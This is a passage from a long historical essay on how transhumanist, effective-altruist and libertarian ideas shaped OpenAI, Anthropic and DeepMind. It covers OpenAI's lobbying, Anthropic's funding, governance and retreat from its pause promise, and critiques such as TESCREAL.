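OpenAI's attitude to regulation changed later than its attitude to openness. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. He called regulation "urgent", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). The following week he, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful AI projects.

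Critics suspected that Altman wanted licences to keep out smaller competitors. He had said that smaller companies should be exempt, and his request was consistent with what he had written in 2015, when he had no AI company to protect. But OpenAI was less enthusiastic about actual legislation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that it had lobbied the European Union to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's strictest category. In August 2024 it opposed a Californian bill that would have required safety plans and held developers responsible for catastrophes, arguing that the federal government should set the rules.

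In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies which cooperated voluntarily with federal officials should be exempt from state AI laws, and warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. In May Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require the government's approval before a company could release a powerful model, although he had asked for nearly the same requirement two years earlier.

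In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Brockman and his wife were among its largest donors, giving as individuals rather than on OpenAI's behalf. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety law for the most capable models, and it spent heavily against him in his 2026 campaign for Congress.

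Altman could point to improved Chinese models and a new administration that opposed strict rules. But OpenAI's interests explain the timing at least as well. A licensing agency was a distant prospect in 2023, while the state laws of 2024 and 2025 would have imposed duties on the company almost immediately.

This still differed from the Extropians' politics. In January 2025 Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce a $500 billion plan for data centres, and that June OpenAI won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Max More and his friends would have disliked an alliance between the state and a favoured company almost as much as a licensing agency.

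## What did Anthropic inherit, and what did it do differently?

Anthropic's seven founders came from OpenAI. They encountered the older circle's arguments mostly secondhand, mainly through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good. Holden Karnofsky, who did much to connect the movement with the company, was at first a severe critic of the Singularity Institute.

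### An unfavourable review

Karnofsky, a former hedge fund analyst, co-founded GiveWell in 2007 to find the charities that achieve the most with each dollar. Supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking GiveWell to evaluate it. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute.

He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence, had a formal argument that it was Friendly, and had persuaded 100 of the world's best-qualified people to check the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, which he thought understated the danger. He argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can try something, see what happens and adjust, and that the institute proposed to place "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory"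 without testing the theory.

Karnofsky also believed the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out a route and shows it to the driver, who is free to take another. He called this kind of program a tool, and expected that AGI could work the same way. An agent carries out the plan it has chosen. He thought the institute was encouraging people to build agents, so its work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase that risk. He underestimated how much people would want agents. Companies, including Anthropic, now sell AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice.

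He was just as critical of the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He saw few impressive endorsements, and doubted that even Peter Thiel agreed with its central claims, since Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

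### From critic to funder

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and is funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In May, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI would be a major priority that year.

He explained the change that September in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had once assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying. After getting to know some of them, he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the problem combined technical and social questions that nobody was responsible for. The history of philanthropy also gave him more examples than he expected of people who did great good by reasoning alone, without constant feedback. He had distrusted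 effective altruists who drew strange conclusions from simple logic, but now he regarded the movement as the nearest thing his foundation had to a peer group.

Karnofsky had agreed with the institute about the problem but not the solution, and his foundation's grants reflect this. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. In March of that year it had given OpenAI eight times as much, also over three years.

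Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the reasons for the larger grant. The foundation thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It cared more about being close to the people doing the work than about what the money would buy. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week. Much of the case for Anthropic four years later was the same.

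The foundation also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela later married, and he has worked at Anthropic since 2025. Muehlhauser moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Carlsmith, a philosopher, has since described leaving Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

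Open Philanthropy was right to publish these relationships, but they make its judgement weaker evidence, because people who live together and share a worldview are likely to overestimate how careful the others are. The "effective altruist" label shouldn't be given too much weight either, since Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify as one.

### Leaving OpenAI

Dario Amodei, a physicist by training, was OpenAI's vice-president of research and led the team behind GPT-3. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model will improve when its developers use more data and computing power. These laws made spending heavily on a larger model much less risky.

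Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counts at least nine colleagues who left with him besides his sister, while Contrary Research puts the eventual total at 14 people, including her. By his own account, the group believed that models would keep improving almost without end as computing power increased, but that scale would not give them good values, so somebody had to work on that separately. He added that they trusted one another. The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI also describes a growing distrust of Sam Altman.

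In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, already a small investor in DeepMind, led the round. Ten years earlier he had defended the Singularity Institute in a long published conversation with Karnofsky. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. In the spring of 2022, when it had about 40 people, Anthropic raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was effective altruism's best-known donor, led that round.

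About $500 million of this came from Bankman-Fried's companies and paid for much of Anthropic's early growth. The companies received non-voting shares, which gave him no control over Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

The two rounds raised $704 million, within the $100 million to $1 billion that Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 to raise from rich believers. Anthropic turned out to need far more. By October 2026 it had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of its prospectus (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sympathetic donors could provide enough money to start a frontier laboratory, but only companies such as Amazon and Google, and then the stock market, could provide enough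 to keep it running.

Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the first round from ordinary venture capitalists but chose him because they did not want the profit motive to play a large part at the start. He concedes that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. His policy has been to invest and spend the proceeds on safety. Wei Dai also had a chance to invest in Anthropic but declined because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or give himself a financial reason to think well of them.

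### The case for a careful laboratory

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the company's reasoning, which starts from the expectation that very powerful AI may arrive within about a decade, whatever Anthropic does. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold each year, and the models had improved predictably. Training one still cost much less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so that growth had plenty of room to continue. The founders would have liked the change to take centuries, but felt they had to prepare for what they expected.

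They then argued that safety researchers need the most capable models. Some dangers, such as an AI that deceives the people training it, may appear only when models approach human ability. Some safety methods also fail on small models. Constitutional AI, for example, needs a model capable enough to criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a written list of principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need experiments on them to convince anyone else.

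Few universities or charities could afford such models, so the work required a company willing to put safety first. A company at the frontier might also influence its competitors by publishing safety methods and making promises they felt obliged to match, and it could show lawmakers what was practical. Amodei calls this a race to the top. Anthropic later described its position as "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to others, in a passage that kouteiheika quoted critically on Hacker News.

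There is some evidence of this influence. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter precautions to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents within nine months. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds that such policies served as a foundation for California's 2025 law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But the British government had also asked the leading companies for safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

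The founders admitted that they did not know how hard safety would be. If it was easy, Anthropic would make little difference to the danger of catastrophe. If it was difficult but possible, they hoped to find methods that everyone could use. If it was impossible, Anthropic's task would be to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world could stop. That last duty is unusual for a company, because it would have to gather evidence against its own business when its models were most valuable.

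This resembles Yudkowsky's old reasoning about who should build a Friendly AI. In both cases a small group expects AI to come anyway and trusts itself to be more careful than whoever else would build it. However, Yudkowsky's plan required one team to finish first and get everything right before switching the machine on. Anthropic's founders expected to work alongside competitors and learn from a series of imperfect models. This is closer to what Shane Legg and Karnofsky had recommended, so Anthropic's methods owe more to the institute's critics than to the institute.

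### Does a careful competitor speed up the race?

A lab that stays at the frontier to study AI's dangers also gives every other lab one more rival to beat. In a 2023 document, Anthropic acknowledged this as a "difficult trade-off". It said it must make every effort not to accelerate dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on outdated systems. Matuschak, in his notes titled *Anthropic*, was unpersuaded because the document hardly mentioned incentives. He asked why founders, investors and employees would resist going faster when they would all gain enormously from it.

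At first they did resist. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, though it could have released a chatbot months before ChatGPT. It didn't launch Claude until March 2023, after the gap between Claude and what the public could use had narrowed. It also said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable.

The restraint did not last long. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic also told them that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Robin Hanson had warned in 2008 that people who expect a fight to the finish will start one. Some of Anthropic's supporters, reportedly including Moskovitz, had believed that it would not push the frontier forward at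 all. The 2023 document contains no such promise, but a sympathetic reader might understandably have inferred one.

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, by October 2026 Anthropic's business plan centered on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and the company was telling investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Yudkowsky had planned a seed AI to do much the same thing, though he wanted to keep investors out.

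Anthropic's defenders reply that if people who worry about AI refuse to work on it, others will carry on without them. In their view, refusing might delay AI by a few months, but it would leave only careless people at the frontier. *The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, adds that the company's safety work depends on access to the best technology, so a failed training run or a missed breakthrough would set back safety too.

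The strength of this reply depends on how much Anthropic itself changes the speed of the race. It was weakest at the beginning, because the founders had done a great deal to make rapid progress seem inevitable by building GPT-3 and publishing the scaling laws, which showed competitors where to spend their money. Several companies in two countries now have comparable models, so one company's withdrawal would probably delay the rest only slightly. That makes the reply stronger, although Anthropic helped create the situation.

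### Who can overrule the company?

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation because they did not want to rely entirely on their own good intentions. OpenAI's company took the same legal form four years later. In 2021, the public purpose in Anthropic's legal documents was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement, and later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for neglecting this purpose. Developing advanced AI is also part of the purpose itself, so the purpose is an odd basis for arguing that the company should stop.

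The more original safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it divided money and power among five kinds of share. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

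| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
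| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' single share carries almost the same voting power as the 51.2% stake that OpenAI's other founders had considered dangerous in Elon Musk's hands. But seven people must share it, and it does not elect most of the board. It disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days. Even so, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote on at least some questions, which may be fairer to them but does not make the trustees more independent.

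The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. The original five included Christiano and several people from charities close to effective altruism. The current chair, Neil Shah, is a former managing director of GiveWell, but the others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Lichtenberg reports that one of the five seats is empty. The trust's early board picks, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, were best known for building the technology companies Confluent and Netflix. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

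Anthropic's trust is still a stronger check than DeepMind's ethics board, because the trustees are publicly known and can replace directors without a parent company's approval. But nobody outside Anthropic has seen them use that power against the founders' wishes.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's most demanding promise in the original Responsible Scaling Policy was to pause if a model was about to reach an AI Safety Level for which the protections were not ready. The policy sorted models into these levels so that more dangerous abilities required stronger protection against theft, misuse and loss of control. Earlier that year, Anthropic had said it wanted to make commitments that outsiders could check.

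On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its reasoning that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes another of Anthropic's reasons, that governments now put competitiveness first and safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

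Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the old duty with others. The company must publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks its models pose, some of which outside experts review. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has since published one such review. According to *Time*, Anthropic would still delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic would judge both conditions itself. It lists three further revisions to the policy between February and the end of May.

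The reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's argument in 2001 against giving up AI. It is a serious argument, but it is in tension with Anthropic's founding claim that a laboratory at the front could persuade rivals to follow its example. The company now said that rivals would not follow if doing so required a large sacrifice. Perhaps both are true, and competitors will copy a published framework but not a pause. In that case the race to the top covers only precautions that require little sacrifice, and Anthropic has the least influence where it would matter most.

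Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave Anthropic some credit for admitting the change instead of quietly breaking its promise later. He thought the company had basically given up on firm limits and would now release a model whenever it was satisfied with its own arguments. Critics who declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" also cited the decision.

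### The quarrel with the Pentagon

On the day the new policy took effect, Amodei was in Washington to meet Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Anthropic had held a military contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the armed forces used Claude on classified networks. Hegseth wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He argued that today's models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

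Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week. When Amodei did not give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant mainly for firms that foreign adversaries might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

Anthropic sued in March. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling may not have settled the whole dispute, because Hegseth had relied on two supply-chain laws and Anthropic had challenged the use of the other in a different court. The government also restricted the company in 2026 with an export control directive to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Anthropic announced on its website.

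Amodei's refusal was narrower than the old libertarian distrust of the state. Hal Finney, who had warned the Extropians in 1993 about government surveillance, wanted to give people software that the state could not control. Pentagon officials complained that a private company was trying to dictate to an elected government, but Amodei had sold software to the state, was willing to go on doing so, and objected to two particular uses. He relied on a contract and then on the courts.

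The dispute also shows that Yudkowsky's early idea of taking an AI project abroad or underground to avoid the government would not work for a company with thousands of employees, enormous data centres and plans to sell shares in New York.

### Which laws does Anthropic want?

Amodei has asked for regulation more consistently than Altman. In June 2025 he wrote in the *New York Times* against a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, and in September Anthropic endorsed California's new law on large developers. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favoured AI safeguards, in opposition to the fund that Greg Brockman had helped finance. One aim of the company's safety roadmap is to give policymakers a practical way to manage AI risks across the industry.

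Anthropic has been much less enthusiastic about letting officials intervene before any harm occurs. In 2024 it asked California to remove that power from the stricter bill that OpenAI opposed. After the legislature weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it.

The same preference appeared in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated confidentially in Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would test models but would not need a licence. To block one, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would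 rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

An anarcho-capitalist would not have drafted any of this. Requiring proof in court protects companies from spiteful officials, whom Anthropic had recent reason to worry about. But it also leaves the burden of proof on the government, which knows less about a new model than its developer does and may have very little time. Anthropic had excused its retreat from pausing partly by citing the lack of federal action, and Mowshowitz reports that it told investors it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A law could bring that about, but Anthropic's draft would not have let the government order a slowdown until a catastrophe was close.

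## How much did these ideas shape the labs?

People who belonged to the older transhumanist circle, or had absorbed its arguments, appear in the early history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is harder to judge how much difference they made, because a founder can take an investor's money and ignore the investor's opinions, or might have raised the same money elsewhere.

The circle could have influenced a lab in four ways. Its members could have helped found the lab, or its supporters could have funded it. The founders could have acted on the circle's arguments, such as the argument that a careful group should build AGI before a careless one does. The circle's distrust of government could also have led them to choose a private organisation. The table rates the evidence for each, with effective altruists counted as indirect heirs of the circle.

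| Channel | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Partial: Legg, but not Hassabis or Suleyman | Weak: no leading founder came from the circle | Partial: mostly through effective altruism |
| Money | Strong: Thiel's fund, later Tallinn | Partial: Thiel was one of several donors | Strong: Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried |
| Arguments | Partial: Legg knew them well but rejected some | Strong: someone should get there before Google | Strong: a careful lab belongs at the frontier |
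| Private organisation | Weak: a university could not pay for it | Weak: the founders favoured regulation | Weak: charities could not afford the models |

The evidence for libertarian influence is the weakest. All three groups of founders had practical reasons for going private that didn't depend on thinking government was useless or hostile. Still, there is little sign that any of them began by asking a government to run the project, and they could have picked up libertarian habits of thought without adopting the theory behind them.

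### From eugenics to AGI

The best-known version of the claim that these ideas shaped the labs comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe. Rationalists, in this sense, are the community around Yudkowsky's site LessWrong. Longtermists, who once included Torres, believe that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

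*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument, which begins with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. He and later eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the 1990s, genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres see the transhumanists as a second wave of eugenics. They argue that the other movements in the bundle are closely tied to transhumanism, share many of its members, and keep the first eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ. In their view, a superintelligence would be the superior being this tradition had always wanted, and could build the promised utopia.

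Torres, in *TESCREAL*, applies this to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by name, and concludes that the race to AGI began to fulfil a "cosmic mission". In an earlier Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that profit drives Google and Microsoft but calls the ideology "no less integral". Gebru and Torres also accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. In its strongest form, their claim is that believers started the race and set its goal, and that companies joined in to make money.

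Gebru and Torres also conclude that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what people should and should not use it for. They would rather see systems with a well-defined purpose. This is a serious argument about safety, but its strength doesn't depend on what the people who started the race believed.

The history is more convincing on people and money than on eugenics. The early transhumanist Julian Huxley is a real link to eugenics, as he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But Huxley put his hopes in UNESCO, and many eugenicists relied on the state to sterilise people by force, while the Extropians wanted the state to leave everyone's body alone. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", meaning eugenics by individual choice. Both kinds are open to objection, but the Extropians did not get their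 politics from coercive state eugenics.

Gebru and Torres have evidence of prejudice too. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that racism, sexism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. One example is a racist message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s. He apologised for it in 2023, though Torres objects that he did not withdraw its claim about race and intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the humanity these movements promise to save does not really include Black people and other marginalised groups. This evidence is a good reason to ask who would benefit from the founders' plans, but it explains much less about why they started companies. OpenAI's founding emails, for example, are mostly about Google, hiring, money and control.

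### A wider faith in technology

The science journalist Adam Becker makes a broader claim in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. According to Kirkus Reviews, he describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that many investors and executives share, and traces it to science fiction, including the racist and authoritarian undertones of some early stories. He blames groupthink in the technology industry for the lack of scepticism. Becker's claim is easier to defend than the claim that these ideas passed from Galton to Sam Altman, because it requires only that the people with the money had similar hopes.

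In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, Farrell (2025) thinks the hopes are much older than science fiction. He compares today's investors to Rudolf II, the Holy Roman Emperor who squandered his realm's money on alchemists who promised him the Philosopher's Stone. This creates a difficulty for Becker, because if rich men have wanted for centuries to live forever, the wish alone cannot explain why they started spending billions on AI in the 2010s. The comparison is also imperfect, since AI companies sell programs that do useful work, while Rudolf's alchemists never made any gold.

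*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes a broader belief that technology is the main cause of social change and the best way to solve any problem. An early form was the "Californian Ideology" of the 1990s, which combined free-market economics with the hope that technology would let people bypass inefficient political institutions. If this is right, the Extropians and the labs' founders may resemble each other because they drew on the same culture, and the labs might have turned out much the same even if nobody had read *Extropy*. DeepMind fits this explanation less well because its founders were in London, though they too had to go to California to raise money.

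Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls Becker's book an ideologically charged pamphlet and objects most to its attack on the study of risks to human survival. He rightly argues that humanity has no future unless it gets through those risks. But this argument defends the ideas, and it doesn't count against the claim that they led people to found AI companies.

### One movement or several?

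James Hughes, the left-wing transhumanist who surveyed the movement's politics, and Eli Sennesh attacked the TESCREAL thesis in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They argue that the acronym merges movements that were rivals, and that the thesis relies on guilt by association.

Hughes has good evidence for the first charge, including his surveys of the World Transhumanist Association, where libertarians were a minority. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, a programme from the institute he runs, calls for a "militant, redistributive social democracy". It describes the European Union's rules on AI as a good start and suggests experiments with public ownership of the most powerful models. It also lists AGI among the great projects that government support could speed up, along with reversing ageing and exploring space. Since a transhumanist can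 want AGI and want the state to be in charge of it, transhumanism by itself cannot explain why the labs were private.

People within the bundle also disagree about whether to build AGI. Yudkowsky wants an international ban. Ćirković, who defends transhumanism at least as warmly, calls the idea that advanced AI will exterminate us "unsupported nonsense". The investor Marc Andreessen, who for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", thinks there is a moral duty to develop AI quickly. If the same ideology can lead people to build AGI, to ban it or to dismiss the danger, we can't use it to predict much about which they will do.

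The charge of guilt by association also has some force. Torres defines a TESCREAList as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies". Being linked to an idea is much weaker than believing it, and people in San Francisco would find such links hard to avoid.

Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* gives a fairer account of what the movements share. Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on very little, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will strongly shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would quickly see that both parties believe in elections and free speech, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to understand their disagreements. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist, for example, may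 worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

This seems right, and it shows the limits of the thesis. Knowing that America is a liberal democracy helps explain why both parties want votes, but not which will win. Similarly, the shared assumptions help explain why the founders thought AGI was possible and enormously important when most AI researchers did not, but explaining why they started companies requires something more specific.

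### Motive or justification?

Founders may also use an idea to defend a decision they made for other reasons. Their taste in novels is an example. The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, a socialist who hated the super-rich, set his Culture series in a society without money or compulsory work, run by benevolent superintelligent machines called Minds. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects what technology executives have said about him. Demis Hassabis has called the series "formative" and the best picture of life after AGI. Dario Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that "the Culture's values are a winning strategy". Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg are admirers too.

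This does not make DeepMind and Anthropic socialist companies, just as going to a conference full of libertarians did not necessarily make a founder a libertarian. Boucher and McAvan think executives use Banks's novels as a ready-made vision that makes their work look benevolent, but they do not claim that the novels determined what anyone did. They also note that the novels leave out any need for people to govern themselves once the Minds are in charge. Yudkowsky's Sysop left out the same need, though he reached the idea from the opposite end of politics.

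The claim that AI is coming anyway could also be a justification. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines a 2024 essay in which Altman begins the history of AI with people learning to "melt sand" and make chips from it. The paper argues that this account makes the decisions of particular firms and investors look like a natural process that nobody chose and nobody can reasonably oppose.

That is a fair criticism of something Altman wrote when he already had a company to defend. His 2015 email to Musk is better evidence of what he believed, because he wrote it privately and before OpenAI existed. But it was also a pitch to a very rich man known to fear AI. Anthropic's case is similar. *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, describes Amodei as sincerely alarmed that Altman's conduct might endanger humanity, and adds that Anthropic then used its reputation as the principled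 company. Beliefs can be both sincere and good for business, and the founders themselves may not know which mattered more.

### Did the plan to build Friendly AI start the race?

Wei Dai makes a more specific charge than Gebru and Torres. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he claims that MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI "predictably inspired" others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. He relies on a secondhand account that Shane Legg got the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. Wei Dai looked for Yudkowsky's reasons for the introduction but found none. He adds that the plan made it very hard for advocates of a pause to get attention or money.

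Steven Byrnes replied that Wei Dai was conflating two of Yudkowsky's decisions, one to try to build a Friendly AI and the other to publicize the idea that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else. Yudkowsky could have done either without the other, and the introduction to Thiel was part of the publicity. Byrnes doubted that the attempt to build a Friendly AI did much to speed up the race. He guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail and saw it as a safety group whose work was irrelevant to his own, because DeepMind took a very different technical approach.

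Byrnes accepted that the publicity had probably brought AGI closer. But it had also helped create the field of alignment research, and he thought that people whose lives are at risk should generally be told. He pointed out that Wei Dai himself had urged the institute in 2004 to put more resources into highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI.

The evidence supports Byrnes about rivalry. OpenAI's founders feared Google, and their emails show no sign that they worried about MIRI beating them. The evidence also supports him about publicity. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, which had brought many of the circle's arguments to a wide audience, and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a 2015 essay, Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than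 anyone else to accelerate AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman must have known this would annoy Yudkowsky, who by then wanted the work to stop, so he may not have meant every word literally. But it is a founder's direct statement about influence, and it fits what he and Musk were reading when they planned OpenAI.

But Byrnes's distinction leaves out that the institute, as well as warning people about superintelligence, spread the argument that somebody careful had to build it first because bans would fail. That argument gave people who might otherwise have asked for a law a reason to start a laboratory. Wei Dai's charge is strongest when read this way, and Altman's first email to Musk contains both the warning and the case for building it first.

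Even so, Altman could have reached the idea without MIRI. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt. Altman named his proposal after the Manhattan Project, which followed, though Szilard, unlike Altman, took his fears to a government.

### What else could have produced these labs?

The most obvious rival explanation is that AI started to work. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a competition to recognise objects in photographs, with an error rate of about 15% against 26% for the runner-up. This convinced many researchers that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was the most promising approach. The three men auctioned their tiny company that December, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, beating Microsoft,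 the Chinese search company Baidu, and DeepMind.

If deep learning was the main cause, large companies should have begun hiring its experts in about 2012, whatever their executives thought about the Singularity, and they did. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also fits this explanation, since the Google researchers who published it in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, a practical problem. But the success of deep learning can't explain why DeepMind started two years before the 2012 ImageNet competition, or why its founders aimed at AGI when the term was an embarrassment.

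The cost of computing explains more of what happened later. Given that cost, we would expect any leading lab to come to depend on a giant company, and to publish less once investors expect a return, whatever its founders intended. This describes all three labs well, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI began as a nonprofit that planned to give its research away.

Google's lead best explains OpenAI. If fear of Google was the cause, Google's competitors should have been willing to fund an alternative. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told colleagues in an email that he had become "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in training models. Microsoft invested in OpenAI the next month. But this explanation is not fully independent of the older transhumanist and libertarian circle, because part of the lead that frightened Musk came from DeepMind, which Thiel's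 fund had helped to start.

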